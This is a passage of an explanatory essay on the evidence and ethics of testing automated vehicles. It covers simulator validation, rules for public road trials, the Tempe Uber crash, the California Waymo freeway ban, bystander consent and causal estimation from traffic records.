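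where Ȳ is the average real result in the sample, S̄ the average simulated result in the same sample, and μ_S the simulated average over all situations. The factor β reflects how strongly real results vary with simulated ones.

If simulated stopping distances, for example, are longer on average in the sample than over all situations, the sample was probably harder than usual, and the formula lowers the real average accordingly. If the simulator makes every distance 2 metres too short, the error cancels, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

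With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 real runs are as informative as about 526 without the simulator, and with a correlation of 0.5, as about 133. A poor simulator saves few real runs but need not bias the estimate. The estimate applies only to the place where the real runs happened, so if they were on a track, the simulator makes the result more precise only for the track.

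### What regulators require of a simulator

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must "meet strict credibility criteria", and Connected Automated Driving reports that virtual environments must be validated. The regulation covers vehicles ranging from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

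According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests and a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies on safety assurance and audits rather than explicit performance metrics. Manufacturers must therefore justify much of what counts as a close enough match. Draft guidance for both texts discusses frameworks for simulation credibility but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

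Earlier UN guidelines are more specific about the evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that they recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, and that manufacturers should justify using the simulator for scenarios not covered by that comparison.

The small-car experiment illustrates why that justification matters. On the easy course, neither driving system failed in simulation or in reality, and the simulated paths were within about half a metre of the real ones. On the hard course in the same room, the simulation results were wrong for both systems. A manufacturer who had compared simulation and reality only on the easy course would have missed these errors.

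Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for consumers, also combines virtual tests with physical checks. Its protocol allows simulations with idealised perception, in which the software receives correct information about its surroundings. That is reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers after detecting something. But it would have hidden every failure of the modular system on the hard course, because the real car completed all eight runs when it received the obstacles' exact positions.

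Evidence that a simulation is credible can also go out of date, because a new sensor, a retrained ADS or a simulator update may change the reality gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods to determine which comparisons with reality remain valid after such a change and which need repeating. An ADS that is updated often therefore needs continuing physical tests alongside the simulated ones.

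## When it is permissible to expose the public to a road experiment

Engineers have to check results from tracks and simulators against real traffic, and each check puts people near a vehicle whose safety is still uncertain. Under the strict rule of Koopmann and colleagues, researchers may run such an experiment only if they are reasonably certain that it will not increase criticality. Some interventions are impermissible, such as making black ice on a public road to reduce friction.

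Researchers can sometimes study a dangerous factor by removing it rather than adding it. Suppose a road authority randomly picks 100 of 200 icy stretches of road and grits them twice as often. No stretch becomes more dangerous, and the difference in critical braking between the two groups is evidence of how ice affects driving on roads where it already forms.

The rule doesn't specify what the criticality should be compared with. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and an ADS has 3. If each test trip replaces one that a person would have driven, the experiment prevents one injury crash per million miles. If the cars circle a test route only to collect data, the experiment adds three.

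### A dilemma for the strict rule

The rule would allow a trial only when researchers are already reasonably certain that the change is harmless or beneficial, and in those cases a trial seems to add little.

Suppose a developer's best guess is that new software reduces injury crashes by 10%, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The probability that the software increases crashes is then 2.3%, and most people would accept this as reasonable certainty that it does not. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the probability is 31% and the rule forbids the trial, although the developer would learn much more from it.

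But a trial can be worth running even when harm is very unlikely, because it can show how much good a change does. The Danish researchers who fitted bicycles with running lights had little reason to fear that the lights would cause accidents, but they did not know how many accidents the lights would prevent. Reasonable certainty can also be mistaken. In the track tests, some cars did not slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which most people would expect to protect pedestrians at night.

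The dilemma is harder to avoid for new systems, which could improve safety or worsen it. Their developers must either do without a road trial or justify it under a less strict rule.

### Equipoise

Medical researchers often justify randomised trials by appealing to equipoise, which is uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. Doctors may then assign patients at random, because they are not knowingly giving anyone the worse treatment. By the same reasoning, a developer could run a randomised trial of two software versions if well-informed engineers disagree about which is safer.

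The comparison with medicine is weaker for people outside the car. A patient is ill and needs some treatment, but a pedestrian needs neither version of the software. Equipoise between the versions therefore justifies the risk to pedestrians only if the cars would be on the road anyway, running one of the two versions.

Equipoise also doesn't account for how much worse the wrong choice could be. Suppose a new version is equally likely to reduce injury crashes by 20% or to increase them by 20%, so the expected change is zero. If it is instead equally likely to reduce them by 20% or to double them, the expected change is a 40% increase. In both cases, the experts are evenly divided about which version is better, but in the second, the trial is expected to do other road users more harm than good.

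Researchers can limit the harm, though not eliminate it, by checking the results as they come in and stopping the trial early if the new version proves more dangerous. If the new version doubled a rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles, it would cause 352 additional injury crashes over the 88 million miles per arm needed to detect a 20% reduction. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling after 5.9 million miles per arm, by which point it would have caused about 24 additional crashes.

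### Caps on added risk, and the Tempe crash

A regulator could instead allow some added risk up to a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is one additional injury crash, and engineers are confident that the new version is at most 10% worse than the old one. If the old version has 4 injury crashes per million miles, the new one may drive 2.5 million miles. With that distance in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction in injury crashes of roughly 90% or more. A limit low enough to reassure the public may therefore allow too few miles to learn much.

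Safeguards reduce the risk per mile and so allow more miles under the same cap. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by an expert group set up by the European Commission, calls for clear standards for testing on open roads. The standards would specify which tests must come first, what mix of audits and certification to use, and which measures, such as a safety driver or confinement to a fixed area, would protect road users who do not know about the test. Developers would also have to show that these measures work.

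A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why that evidence matters. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's ADS hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because of concerns about false alarms, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

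The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its emergency braking on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

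These results may be optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and according to the NTSB, the braking system could reduce speed by at most 30 mph, so a car travelling at 44 mph would still be moving at 14 mph or more. However, a track test supports the main point. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

The test car thus lacked a protection for pedestrians that the same model had when it left the factory. The strict rule forbids such a test. Equipoise could not justify it either, since nobody had reason to think pedestrians were safer with emergency braking off. The risk was also avoidable, since by the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's systems on.

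Uber's main safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Suppose an attentive operator catches 90% of an ADS's dangerous errors and one who is looking away catches none. If the operator looks away 34% of the time, the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 41%. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Researchers who rely on operators to catch errors therefore need to measure how often those operators intervene in time.

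### Small changes to a system with a good record

The risk is easier to justify if the system is already much safer than human drivers. Suppose it has 1 injury crash per million miles and human drivers have 4. A new version that is 20% worse would still have only 1.2. The trial satisfies the strict rule if the new version is compared with human drivers, but not if it is compared with the previous version.

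A small change to the software can still have a large effect on safety. Uber's one-second delay, for example, was a single design choice. The European expert group therefore requires that each new model or update of an automated vehicle not increase physical harm. A developer can't meet this requirement with a good average across all its vehicles.

Such trials also yield little information about crashes, because detecting a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 injury crashes per million miles would take about 1.5 billion miles per arm.

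### Phased exposure, and the California freeway ban

London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to introduce automated vehicles in stages, as American regulators do with new drugs. The regulator would approve the hardware and software only for specified conditions. A delivery truck that serves a few fixed routes and an identical truck that delivers anywhere in a city would need separate approvals. There are three stages of testing:

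- **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulators and controlled physical environments, where developers look for the conditions in which the vehicle fails.
- **Transitional testing** takes place on real roads under close monitoring. It starts in easy conditions, and the developers deliberately add harder ones.
- **Confirmatory testing** measures reliability in uncontrolled conditions. At first, trained engineers supervise the vehicle and log every intervention.

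The regulator could restrict sales, require changes and stop a test that goes wrong. London and Danks consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative, because it gives no details of the driving conditions.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from an undiscovered fault. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous incident once every 100,000 miles on average, each car drives 100 miles a day, and the company needs ten days after the first incident to find the cause and stop. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have an average of ten more incidents in that time, while a fleet of ten would have 0.1. But the small fleet may not reveal the fault. Ten cars would take 100 days to drive 100,000 miles, and the probability that they would have no incident in that distance is 37%. After 300 days and 300,000 miles, it is 5%.

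Phased exposure reduces the dilemma but does not resolve it. Each stage on real roads is run because nobody yet knows how the vehicle will perform in the new conditions, so the strict rule could forbid it. London and Danks concede that this means testing on people who never consented. They answer that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that a regulator with the power to intervene makes it safer. This is a good argument for phased exposure over unsupervised release, but it does not establish how much risk a stage may add. London and Danks leave the safety benchmarks to the regulator, in consultation with the public.

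California's Department of Motor Vehicles used a power of this kind in November 2026 against Waymo, whose expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company had begun carrying passengers on freeways the year before. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, in San Francisco, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

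On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Similar incidents had occurred in May. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban covers commercial service and driverless testing, and lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

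The department withdrew permission for one set of conditions and left it in place for the others, as London and Danks recommend. Waymo's cars kept driving on ordinary streets, and the company said it would continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo, so a trial that counted only crashes would not have recorded them. The department acted because the cars had repeatedly driven into places where people work. Waymo's good overall crash record is weak evidence about construction closures, which make up a tiny share of all miles. The case also shows that phased exposure can leave a dangerous fault in place, since the incursions recurred even though, as Paoletto reports, corrective measures were already in force.

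### Positive risk balance and the distribution of risk

Construction workers may face a new danger even if automated vehicles reduce the total number of injuries. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) requires a positive risk balance, under which unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep automated vehicles off the road if the vehicles clearly cause less harm overall than human drivers. The invented figures below meet this condition.

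| Injuries per million miles | Human drivers | ADS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 3.0 | 1.5 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 0.6 | 0.75 | +25% |
| Cyclists | 0.4 | 0.5 | +25% |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.75 | −31% |

The total falls by almost a third, but pedestrians and cyclists are worse off, and a trial could easily miss the harm to them. If each injury comes from a separate crash, 34 million miles per arm are enough to detect the fall in the total, but detecting the rise among pedestrians takes 470 million. After 34 million miles per arm, the researchers would expect about 20 pedestrian injuries with human drivers and 25 with the ADS, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

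The German commission's own report contains grounds for objecting to such a system. One of its rules is that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission also finds that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in unavoidable crashes could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows who will suffer the rare side effects.

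The commission made that argument about unavoidable crashes, but it applies equally to licensing. The system in the table fails the test because someone who walks and cycles but never travels by car gets only the higher risk.

The European expert group requires that no category of road user be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, and holds that benefits such as less congestion cannot make up for more injuries. The group would also let regulators require automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities in risk. For example, if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, the vehicles could give them more space, provided that total harm to other groups does not rise above its current level.

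Whether this condition is met depends on how finely one divides road users. Pedestrians as a whole could become safer while those in dark clothing were hit more often, and no trial is large enough to check every such group. A practical version would require researchers to name the groups before the trial, test the vehicle's response to each on a track, and monitor near misses as well as injuries.

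### The argument from delay

Delaying automated vehicles out of caution can also lead to deaths. Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, made this argument in 2016, after 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him as warning that anyone who waits for perfect vehicles will wait a very long time.

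In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives could be saved by releasing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, early release saved more lives than waiting under every combination of conditions they examined.

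These scenarios assume that the vehicles are 10% safer, but a regulator deciding whether to release them does not know that. A trial would need about 150 billion miles per arm to detect a 10% reduction from 1 death per 100 million miles.

Suppose an ADS is about to take over 1% of American driving, which accounts for 350 of the country's 35,000 road deaths a year. If its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, each year of delay results in 70 deaths it would have prevented, whereas if its rate is 20% higher, each year of use adds 70 deaths. If these are the only two possibilities, release saves lives on average when the lower rate is more likely, but the strict rule would forbid release even if the lower rate had a probability of 60%.

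A trial is a compromise between the two positions. With a tenth of the planned fleet, the developer would risk 7 additional deaths a year instead of 70, but would save only 7 lives instead of 70 if the system is safer. The trial fleet would drive about 3.5 billion miles a year, easily enough to detect a 20% change in injury crashes, though not in deaths. When a new system's safety is uncertain, the argument from delay therefore supports a large trial more strongly than general release.

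Critics also dispute that early release would bring the benefits sooner. London and Danks accept that their proposal would slow development but expect the gains in safety to outweigh the delay, as such gains do for drugs. They warn that crashes of poorly made vehicles could make people distrust all automated vehicles, delaying the benefits of the good ones. The European expert group also rejects the assumption that technical progress alone will reduce road deaths.

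A moral objection is that lives saved elsewhere do not make up for the death of someone hit by a test vehicle. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving refuses to offset one person's life against others' in an emergency, but it also holds that introducing automated systems may be ethically required if they can reduce harm. These positions are compatible if automation lowers the risk to everyone, because each person has a reason to accept it in advance. Pedestrians have no such reason if automation shifts risk onto them, even if it saves more lives in total.

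Some trials cause no delay, because a company rarely has enough vehicles to start everywhere at once. If it has permission to enter ten similar districts over two years, it can choose the order at random and use the districts still waiting as the control group, much like the Danish trial in which some cyclists waited a year for their yellow jackets. With only ten districts, the trial could detect only a large effect. The regulator would still have to decide beforehand that the vehicles were safe enough to enter the first district.

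## Consent when the people at risk are other road users

Residents of that first district would share their streets with the vehicles whether or not they agreed to it. In medicine, researchers must normally get people's consent before exposing them to a risk. Koopmann and colleagues say this is almost impossible in real traffic but do not explain why. The reason is different for the people inside the vehicle and the people around it.

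### The parts of informed consent

Informed consent has four parts: information, understanding, voluntariness and freedom to withdraw. *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences [CIOMS], 2016) requires researchers to explain the study, make sure the person has understood, avoid undue pressure, and let participants leave at any point without retribution. *Protection of Human Subjects* (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2021), the American regulation known as the Common Rule, also requires researchers to describe the foreseeable risks and, if the risk is more than minimal, explain whether injured participants will get compensation or treatment.

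| | Safety operator | Passenger | Driver in the next lane | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, if the employer discloses known faults | Yes, before the ride | At most, markings on the car | Often none |
| Understanding | Training can test it | Possible, but a ticked box does not prove it | Nobody can check | Nobody can check |
| Voluntariness | Doubtful if the job depends on it | Yes, if there is another way to travel | No | No |
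| Withdrawal | Can stop, perhaps at a cost | Can get out at the next safe place | Can turn off, but only after meeting the car | Can step back, if there is time |

The operator can consent, but CIOMS warns that people who depend on a researcher may find it hard to refuse, and recommends that a neutral person normally ask for their consent. Researchers must also renew consent when the study changes substantially or new information about its risks emerges. If a test car gets new software every month, an operator who agreed in January may face a different risk by March.

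The passenger can consent too, though companies may ask for that consent poorly. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) argue that the language of typical software licence agreements would not be enough to obtain it. They also doubt that all Tesla owners who switch on driving features labelled "beta" realise they are taking part in a test.

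Researchers cannot get consent from other drivers and pedestrians before a road test because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Suppose a test car drives 100 miles a day and passes 30 other road users per mile, or 3,000 a day. Explaining the test to each of them for five minutes would take 250 hours.

Writing to every resident beforehand would not solve the problem, because some would refuse. If 99.9% agreed, the car would still meet three objectors a day on average, and would have only a 5% chance of meeting none on a given day. The developer cannot switch the car off whenever an objector comes into view, and the objector cannot reasonably stay off public roads. The Danish cyclists who tried out running lights could volunteer because the lights were on their own bicycles.

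### Whether bystanders are research subjects

A developer might reply that pedestrians need not consent because they are not taking part in the research. HHS defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's environment for research purposes can count as an intervention.

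Putting new software in passing cars arguably changes a pedestrian's environment. Researchers who count hard braking obtain information about the car, while those who measure pedestrians' reactions or count their injuries obtain information about the pedestrians. Oddly, the definition therefore makes researchers who monitor harm to pedestrians more likely to owe them the protections of research subjects than researchers who ignore that harm.

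Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, conclude only that members of the public "may or may not be" research subjects, but think the ethical problem is the same either way because the research puts these people at risk.

Video from the car's cameras doesn't settle the matter either, because behaviour on a street is mostly not private in the sense of the American definition. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* points out that people whom a participant's sensors happen to record are not human subjects, so a review board might not consider their rights.

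The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) uses a slightly different test. Someone is a participant if they are the intended recipient of the intervention, if they are the direct target of a change to their environment, or if researchers interact with them or obtain their identifiable private information to collect data about them. By this test, patients do not become participants merely because their doctor receives training as part of a trial. The doctor must still act in their interest and follow professional standards.

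New software replaces the judgement that was supposed to protect the pedestrian, so the developer's possible comparison of the car to the doctor and the pedestrian to the patient fails on the most important point. A trial that sends human drivers a leaflet about pedestrians is much closer to the medical example.

If bystanders do not count as research subjects, they may get less protection than the passenger who volunteered. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that American research rules mention only risks to subjects. Some writers doubt that review boards should consider anyone else, while others argue that researchers must avoid harm to outsiders that they can foresee and prevent. The second view is more convincing, because a pedestrian's injuries are just as serious whether or not the pedestrian counts as a subject.

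Medical researchers face a similar problem when they deliberately infect volunteers, who may pass the infection on. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, some ethicists want researchers to seek consent from the outsiders at risk or from their communities. Researchers can avoid the need for this consent by isolating the volunteers until they are no longer contagious. A closed track isolates a test vehicle in the same way, but researchers can't isolate the vehicle in a road trial because they need to find out how it behaves among other people.

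### When a trial may assign whole communities

A cluster randomised trial assigns groups, such as hospitals or towns, instead of individuals. People in these groups sometimes cannot avoid the intervention, as in CIOMS's example of adding fluoride to a town's drinking water. Researchers may still run such trials, but an ethics committee has to waive the requirement for consent.

Weijer and colleagues set two conditions for a waiver. The study must be infeasible without it, and the study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. CIOMS adds that the research must have important social value. The general American waiver also requires minimal risk and impracticability, along with three further conditions:

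- If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably do without it.
- The waiver does not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Researchers give subjects relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

A community leader cannot consent on behalf of the community's members. Weijer and colleagues argue that someone may decide for another person only if they know that person's values well and that person cannot decide alone. A mayor does not know each resident's values well, and competent adults can decide for themselves. But when a trial substantially affects a community's interests, researchers should get permission from whoever has legitimate authority over it. Researchers may also show respect by putting up posters or sending out leaflets, but this does not count as getting consent.

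### A city that randomises its districts

Suppose a company already runs driverless taxis throughout a city of a million people. The city creates 40 districts of equal population and picks 20 by lot to get a new software version for a year. Each version drives 10 million miles. The old version has 3 injury crashes per million miles. Engineers expect the new one to do better, but cannot rule out a rate of 3.6.

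Randomising districts is reasonable because cars with one version affect the traffic around cars with the other. Avoiding asking for consent would not be an acceptable reason. If we treat the residents as participants, which is the stricter assumption, the conditions apply as follows.

| Condition for a waiver | The city's trial |
|---|---|
| Infeasible without a waiver | Met for other road users, but not for passengers |
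| Important social value | Doubtful if the outcome is injury crashes |
| No more than minimal risk | Met on the usual definition |
| No needless use of identifiable information | Met if the company removes faces and number plates |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Met if injured people keep every legal claim they would otherwise have |
| Information afterwards | Met if the city publishes the results |

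Passengers do not meet the first condition for a waiver of consent because the company can ask them before each ride. *Informed consent in cluster randomised trials* argues that the need for consent depends on who receives the intervention, not on whether the trial randomises people or districts. Researchers therefore have to consider consent separately for each group of participants and each part of the study. London, Taljaard and Weijer warn that making waivers easier to obtain just because a trial randomises groups would create a loophole in research oversight.

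The social value of the trial is doubtful because the trial is too small. With 10 million miles per arm, it could reliably detect a fall in injury crashes only if the fall were about 60% or more, and differences between districts would make detection somewhat less reliable. Counting hard braking would give a clear result much sooner, if hard braking is a good substitute for injuries here.

Minimal risk is the hardest condition to judge. In the worst case, the new version causes 0.6 × 10 = 6 additional injury crashes. If each crash injures one resident, 6 of the 500,000 people in the districts with the new version are injured, or 1.2 per 100,000. If ordinary traffic injures 500 per 100,000 every year, the new version adds about a quarter of one per cent to residents' existing annual risk.

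HHS defines minimal risk by comparing the probability and magnitude of harm in the research with those of daily life, and the trial in this city easily meets that standard. Six people would still be hurt, however, and ten cities running the same trial could injure 60 while keeping the risk to each resident minimal. The comparison also allows more risk where the roads are more dangerous, which is hard to defend as a way of protecting the people who use them.

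The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If delivery riders make up 1% of the residents and suffer half of the additional injuries, their added risk is 60 per 100,000, fifty times the average. A committee should therefore consider the risk to the most exposed groups and the total number of expected injuries, as well as the risk to the average resident.

People in the districts that keep the old version need protection too. Weijer and colleagues hold that people in a control group must not lose effective care they would have had without the trial. If the new version corrects a known fault, and the company would otherwise have installed it everywhere, withholding it from 20 districts would break this rule.

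The city also needs the authority to give permission. CIOMS requires that a community's representative have authority over the same kind of intervention when it happens outside research. A mayor who can redesign junctions but has no say over vehicle software would not qualify. In California, for example, a state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, barred Waymo from freeways.

American rules contain a second waiver of consent that is not limited to minimal risk. It covers research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials conduct or must approve, if the research would be impracticable without the waiver. A city that tested driverless buses in its own bus service might qualify, but a private taxi company probably would not. A review board would still have to find that the researchers had minimised the risks and that the remaining risks were reasonable given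 the expected benefits.

### Which rules bind a private developer

A company that paid for the city's trial itself could probably ignore most of these conditions. The Common Rule generally applies only to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and Goedicke and colleagues note that most testing of automated vehicles has no federal funding. A university team with a federal grant may therefore need a review board's approval for a test that a company can run on the same street without approval. Agency heads could narrow this gap by using their authority to apply the rule to research that their agencies regulate but do not fund.

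The Ottawa Statement and the CIOMS guidelines are not laws, and both concern health research. By themselves they do not bind a car company in the United Kingdom, the European Union or anywhere else. What developers face instead is traffic and vehicle law, which works through permits, public information and incident reports:

- **United States.** States decide whether and where companies may test. The national road safety agency ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes that involve automated driving.
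- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for permits for driverless passenger services and for official investigators of incidents. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority.
- **European Union.** EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles date from 2022, while permission to test prototypes on the road has come from the member states.

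None of these arrangements involves asking individual bystanders for consent. At best, they fill the role that a community's representative has in research ethics, and how well they do so depends on the details. Goedicke and colleagues compared four systems as they stood by 2024. Singapore required a data recorder, specified its format, and confined tests to a limited area. Sweden let applicants propose their own safety criteria and gave them up to a year to report an incident. Massachusetts asked for information that was not commercially sensitive, which went to a state working group.

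California published companies' reports of collisions and of disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system switches off or the operator takes over. But residents and rival engineers could learn little from many of Waymo's entries, which gave the reason for a disengagement only as "unwanted movement of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances".

### Sharing data in return for the risk

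Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies should have to share test data, partly as a substitute for individual consent. Their model is American emergency medicine research, where patients may be unconscious. A review board can approve such a study without the patients' consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results. In a road test, public authorities would give approval on the community's behalf, and they could do so properly only if they had the data.

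Like equipoise, this model fits patients better than pedestrians. Under the waiver published in the Federal Register (1996), researchers must also try to reach someone who can legally decide for the patient, if there is time, but they cannot do this for a person who is about to cross the road.

The two other arguments for sharing do not depend on consent. One is that secrecy makes testing needlessly dangerous. If five companies' cars all misread the same kind of roadworks, and each company learns only from its own first incident, the public faces five incidents instead of one. The other is fairness, since bystanders bear the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge. Sharing that knowledge gives the public some benefit before the finished product arrives, though it does not help anyone hit during testing.

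The amount of data would depend on what happened:

- In ordinary driving, companies would share enough to show how the car interacts with other road users, almost in real time.
- After a disengagement, they would share enough for other companies to recreate the situation and test their own software.
- After a collision, they would share as much as possible.

Reports of disengagements and collisions would be due within one or two weeks. An independent body would manage access, as the non-profit MITRE does for American aviation safety data.

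Companies can object that this would expose passengers' journeys and the companies' trade secrets. To protect passengers' privacy, Goedicke and colleagues would limit disclosure to failures and near misses, and companies need not reveal where a trip began or ended. But they also want data from ordinary driving, which that limit doesn't cover and which needs separate safeguards. On trade secrets, they argue that American law allows a regulator to demand disclosure. They find it harder to dismiss the claim that forced disclosure takes private property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. The Supreme Court has held that confidential data can count as property. The case for sharing detailed incident data is therefore stronger than the case for sharing everything.

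### Three principles for testing in public

Millar and Heppner apply three principles from medical research to robots and AI systems that can seriously harm people. The principles concern how to treat people during any public test, and could take the form of industry practice, technical standards or law. Millar and Heppner say they are not calling for randomised trials or for onerous testing before release.

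The first is better-informed consent. Developers would tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. This would help passengers and owners of cars with experimental features, but not pedestrians, who have no way to opt out.

The second principle is to leave existing safeguards in place. Medical researchers may not normally withhold the best proven treatment to test a new one. Millar and Heppner regard the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking as the equivalent of that treatment in the Uber crash, and conclude that Uber should not have switched it off. This principle is the most useful of the three for road tests because it protects bystanders without anyone having to identify or ask them.

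The medical rule allows a new treatment to replace an established one if the evidence suggests that it will be at least as good. Likewise, a developer could replace a car's standard emergency braking after showing on a track that its own system does as well in the same traffic conflicts.

The third principle is to report harmful events. Drug companies must report serious reactions that they suspect their products caused, and consumers usually learn about even minor side effects. Millar and Heppner suggest that testing could be halted once similar reports show harm above an agreed threshold, and that people could learn from the reports what they are consenting to. For bystanders, the halt matters more than the information, because it reduces their risk even if they never read a report.

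### Whether democratic authorisation is enough

One can also argue that consent is the wrong standard for traffic. Drivers put each other and pedestrians at risk every day without asking permission. Elected governments decide who may drive, how fast and in what kind of vehicle. On this view, they may license test vehicles just as they license inexperienced drivers.

The comparison with new drivers is strong. Suppose novices have 8 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers have 4, and each novice drives 5,000 miles in the first year. A state with 100,000 novices then accepts 2,000 more injury crashes a year than if average drivers had driven those miles. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles, with 5 injury crashes per million miles, would add 50 compared with average drivers. It would be strange to require individual consent from other road users for the test fleet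 when none is required for novices, who add a larger risk.

But the risk from novice drivers and the risk from test vehicles differ in who gains from them. Most adults were once novice drivers or depend on people who were, so they have received something in return for the risk. Drivers also impose roughly similar risks on one another. A company that tests its cars imposes a risk on pedestrians who impose almost none on it, and it keeps most of the profit. Majority approval doesn't remove this objection, because the people who vote for a test may live far from the test streets, and some of those at risk, such as children and visitors, can't vote.

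Research ethics and the democratic view both allow a trial with the permission of a legitimate authority when the risk is minimal and consent is infeasible. They disagree about larger risks, which research ethics would normally rule out without consent but a legislature might accept. An elected government can reasonably claim the right to make that choice, since it already makes such choices when it sets speed limits. For that claim to be convincing, however, the government's approval should have the same four parts as a person's consent.

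The authority needs information about crashes and near misses, staff who can understand it, enough independence from the company to refuse permission, and the power to withdraw permission later, as California did with its freeway ban. Under the Swedish rules that Goedicke and colleagues described, a company could wait a year before reporting an incident, and by then its test might be over.

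## Causal estimates from ordinary traffic without an experiment

Analysing records of ordinary traffic exposes nobody to a new risk, so it avoids most problems of consent. Koopmann and colleagues prefer this approach, which uses a causal graph to calculate an intervention's effect without carrying it out.

### The back-door condition and the adjustment formula

A back-door path is a route through the graph from a factor X to an outcome Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. In the earlier friction example, rain makes roads slippery and also slows traffic, which creates the back-door path friction ← rain → speed → critical braking. A set of variables S removes the confounding if it meets two conditions:

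- S contains nothing that X influences.
- S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

A set of variables S blocks a path if it contains a common cause or an intermediate variable on that path. A path through a common effect of two variables is already blocked unless S contains that effect or something it influences. For example, rain and frost both make roads slippery. Among slippery roads, those without rain probably have frost, so rain and frost are related within that group even if they are unrelated overall.

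If S meets both conditions, the effect of setting X follows from the adjustment formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s)$$

This formula has the same form as the transport formula, except that the rates and weights come from the same traffic records. In the friction example, rainy and dry situations get equal weight, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 6.0 = 3.5% critical braking for low friction and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.2% for normal friction. An experiment that assigned friction by coin toss would be expected to give the same figures, but here no one altered the road surface.

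### Four answers from one set of records

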